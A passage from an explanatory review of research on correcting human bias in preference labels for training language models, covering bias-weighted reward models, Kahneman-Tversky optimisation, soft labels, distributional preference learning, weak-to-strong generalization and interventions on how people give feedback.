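where D is the judge's estimate of the chance that bias influenced the choice, θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply κ changes around it. On the main dataset, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so κ is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5.

Suppose one answer scores 2 points higher than another. The reward model gives it an 88% chance of being chosen at κ = 1, but only 60% at κ = 0.2. If a labeller chooses the other answer, this is strong evidence against the scores in the first case and weak evidence in the second. The loss gradient with respect to the score gap has a size of κ times the probability the model gave to the rejected answer. This is 1 × 0.88 = 0.88 in the first case and 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12 in the second, so the labeller's choice has about a seventh of the influence at κ = 0.2.

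The method can overturn a biased majority. If three labellers choose the wrong answer with κ = 0.05 and one chooses the right answer with κ = 0.95, the right answer ends up 2.5 points ahead. With κ = 1 for everyone, it would be 1.1 points behind. But the method needs some labellers who resist the bias, because a low κ weakens a choice without reversing it. If all four choose the wrong answer, that answer still comes out ahead.

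Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases. They simulated the labellers by marking the biased answer as preferred in a set share of comparisons. Before training, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time.

| Biased choices for each correct one | Correct answers after training, κ fixed at 1 | Correct answers after training, κ set by the judge |
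|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method greatly reduced the harm, but results got worse as the share of biased choices rose, so it did not exploit the bias.

The first row also suggests that the improvement came from the judge, because labels with one choice each way on every question contain no information about which answer is right. The model's 82.7% is almost the same as the judge's own accuracy (82.2%) at telling the biased answer from the correct one. A judge this accurate could have labelled the questions itself, but Horter and colleagues did not compare their method with that, only with fixed and random values of κ.

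The judge also has to recognise the particular bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points for each of the 21 biases that the judge detected over 85% of the time, but by no more than 1 point for the four it detected less than 55% of the time. The agreement penalty described earlier likewise depends on a detector. AI judges also tend to favour features such as bold text.

The trained model's accuracy also depends on what the judge assesses. In a smaller test with 21 questions, the model was right 54.6% of the time when the judge assessed the labeller's choice, but only 9.4% when it assessed just whether the question was likely to mislead people. The second approach gives less weight to all answers to a misleading question, including correct ones.

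Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model overrule people's stated preferences risks being paternalistic. Overruling people is easier to defend for the Linda puzzle, which has a right answer, than for a preference for warm or detailed answers.

### Does loss aversion make training better?

Other researchers have put a theory of human bias into the training formula itself. According to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a typical person weighs a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, used this theory to design Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. It needs only a good or bad label for each answer, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training minimises the average of λ − v, where

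v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer, and

v = λ_U × σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one.

r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when training began. z is the reference point, an estimate of how much the model has changed overall. λ is the weight given to the answer, which is λ_D if the answer is good and λ_U if it is bad. β controls how quickly the value levels off, and in practice it limits how much the model changes, much as in RLHF.

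Loss aversion would mean setting λ_U higher than λ_D. But both are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion. The table shows how changing parts of the formula affected a seven-billion-parameter model's scores on two sets of reasoning problems. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the method mentioned earlier that trains on pairs of answers.

| Training method | School mathematics | Mixed reasoning tasks |
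|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| Standard KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO with one answer per prompt | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| KTO with double weight on bad answers | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| KTO with double weight on good answers | 43.0% | 45.3% |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO with DPO's curve | 42.5% | 43.2% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the S-shaped curve σ, which levels off at both ends. A loss aversion close to the human figure made both scores worse. Simpler labels don't explain the improvement either, because KTO with DPO's curve did about as well as DPO.

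KTO's curve limits the influence of labels that conflict strongly with the model's probabilities. Suppose labellers call an answer good, but the model gives it such a low probability that β(r − z) is −5. KTO's correction is then about 3% of its maximum strength, whereas under DPO's curve the correction would be twice as strong as at zero. If the label is a mistake, a model trained with KTO mostly avoids learning it.

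Protection against mislabelled data is enough to explain why the formula works. Prospect theory may still have led the researchers to it, since the theory includes a curve that flattens for large gains and losses. The labels behind the table were synthetic, so the improvement there can't have come from matching the biases of human labellers. Ethayarajh and colleagues also say that people almost certainly judge text differently from the money gambles behind the theory.

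The same protection can be harmful if the surprising label is right, for example when a labeller corrects an error that the model makes with high confidence. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may ignore difficult examples that the model needs to learn from. They also show that KTO favours the majority when labels conflict. It can therefore reduce the effect of random errors, but the model still learns a bias that most labellers share.

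KTO's clearest practical advantage is that it can use cheap feedback with unequal numbers of good and bad answers. In one test it still beat DPO after the researchers threw away 90% of the good answers. *MR-Align* (2025), a method for making reasoning models more factual, uses KTO partly because KTO can handle such imbalances.

### Keeping the disagreement

Developers often combine several people's labels into one, which hides how far they disagreed. If seven of ten people think a blurred photo shows a cat and three think it shows a dog, a majority vote records only "cat". A soft label records 70% cat and 30% dog, and training minimises

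−(0.7 × log q_cat + 0.3 × log q_dog),

where q is the probability that the classifier gives each animal. This is lowest when q_cat is 0.7, so the classifier learns to be unsure about photos that people find ambiguous.

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) tested soft labels on small photos of ten kinds of object and found that the labels made classifiers more robust. One comparison gave every photo of a cat the same average soft label, which tests whether people's doubts about the individual photo matter. Another drew single labels at random from people's answers, which on average gives the same training signal as the soft label, but with more noise.

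If seven of ten labellers choose the wrong answer and three choose the right one, a soft label gives the right answer a probability of 30%, whereas a majority label pushes the classifier towards certainty in the wrong one. The soft label limits the harm, but the classifier still rates the wrong answer as more likely.

The text comparisons used to train a reward model usually don't include who made each choice or what they were told to look for. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained without it ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each would win against the others. The count reflects how many people prefer an answer but not how strongly.

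Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on university admissions and whose users are mostly well off. Suppose 80% of users find other information 1 point more useful than details of a grant for low-income students, while the remaining 20% find the grant details 20 points more useful. On average, the grant details are 3.2 points more useful. But users prefer them in only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model scores them 1.4 points lower. The researchers also show that labellers can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

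Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some labellers were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The model detected the conflict without being told which instruction applied. This matters for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. For example, a dangerous answer might score 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores 0 for both. The dangerous answer has the higher average, 1 compared with 0. Subtracting the standard deviation, which is 4, lowers it to −3, so the refusal wins. The researchers report that penalising disagreement greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred jailbroken answers.

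In this case the developers already knew which instruction each labeller had followed, so they could have trained two reward models instead. A wide range of scores also doesn't show which labellers are right, so an accurate correction that half of them reject would lose points just as a dangerous answer does. The method gets useful information only from differences between labellers, so it can't detect a bias they all share, such as a preference for confident wording.

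### When the labeller knows less than the model

Labellers may also be too weak to judge a task at all reliably. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, investigated whether a strong model could still learn from them. They used a small model in place of the labellers. The small model first learned from true labels, then labelled new examples, and a larger model (the student) trained on those labels. The researchers also trained a copy of the larger model on true labels to see how well it could do. They then calculated

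share of the gap recovered = (student's accuracy − small model's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − small model's accuracy).

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the copy trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20%, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
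| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size | Training models of intermediate size in between |
| Predicting people's comparisons of ChatGPT's answers | About 10% | Training the student to continue the answers in the dataset first |

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, rewarding the student for confidence raised the share of the performance gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Results were worst on the task closest to RLHF, and the researchers don't know why.

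A student model can do better than its supervisor because it already contains a lot of knowledge about the task, and training on the labels mainly teaches it which knowledge to use. The student improves on its supervisor most when it can't predict the supervisor's mistakes. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, and the student became much more accurate than the labels. When the mistakes followed a pattern that the student could reproduce, it did little better than its supervisor, although the labels were just as accurate.

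They also tried an extreme case, adding the supervisor's verdict to every question so that the student could copy it. The share recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the reward for confidence, it fell from about 80% to about 5%.

Systematic human biases are likely to be easy to imitate. A reward model can predict a preference for long answers by counting words, and a large language model is trained on so much human writing that it can probably predict many human misconceptions too. In these experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when the supervisors are people. Rewarding confidence could also reinforce a supervisor's misconception if the student has learned the same one from its training text.

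Later theory supports the concern about imitation. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits on the student are the supervisor's accuracy, how well the supervisor's confidence matches that accuracy, and whether the student trains so long that it overfits the labels. The researchers also prove that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. A student that copies every mistake doesn't disagree with its supervisor, so the result guarantees no improvement.

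Horter and colleagues cite Burns and colleagues' work as a reason to expect that even a weak judge of bias could be useful. Their own results offer limited support for this, since the biases the judge could barely detect hardly improved.

### Changing how people give feedback

Developers can also try to make people's choices fit the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using comparisons of routes on a grid. A vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal.

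Suppose neither of two five-move routes reaches the goal. One collects two coins but heads away from the goal, for a total of −3. The other goes straight towards it, for a total of −5. People should prefer the first route if they add up the points, and the second if they look for good decisions. Without any intervention, people's choices fitted the second assumption better. A learner built to assume that people add up the points might wrongly infer that they dislike coins.

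The researchers taught all participants the scoring rules, then tried three ways to make their choices fit one of the two assumptions. They showed one group the relevant figures for each path and trained another to calculate those figures. For a third group, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

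| Intervention | Intended basis for choices | People in the group | Did choices fit it better? | Did the learner infer better preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | Points | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the figures | Decisions | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Points | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Decisions | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different task | Points | 10 | Yes | Yes |
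| Training, then a different task | Decisions | 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Points | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Decisions | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the figures worked well, but a developer could do this only if they already knew what people want. Training people to add up points made their choices fit the formula but led the learner to worse conclusions. This fits Milli and Dragan's warning about judging a model by how well it predicts choices. Training people to judge decisions had no clear effect on their choices in a new task, perhaps because the calculation tired them.

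Changing the question takes the least effort, but its effects were small and not always the intended ones. In a version of the game with random tunnels, one new question significantly shifted people towards an assumption other than the one it was meant to encourage. The results for training and for new questions all come from groups of only nine or ten people, so they need repeating.

There is no evidence yet that this works for language models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language model training compares single answers, where the difference between adding up points and judging decisions largely disappears. The difference could matter more for models that carry out long tasks. For single answers, a developer could ask labellers which one contains fewer factual errors instead of which is better, but Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that a more specific question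 may not remove the bias.

These interventions reduce a mismatch between people and the formula, so they leave less bias for a learner to exploit. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting two sets of comparisons, one in which people judge outcomes and one in which they judge decisions. For example, people would say that winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing it, but that buying a ticket is a bad decision. A learner could learn both kinds of judgement if each comparison were labelled with the question people were answering, but the researchers haven't tested this.
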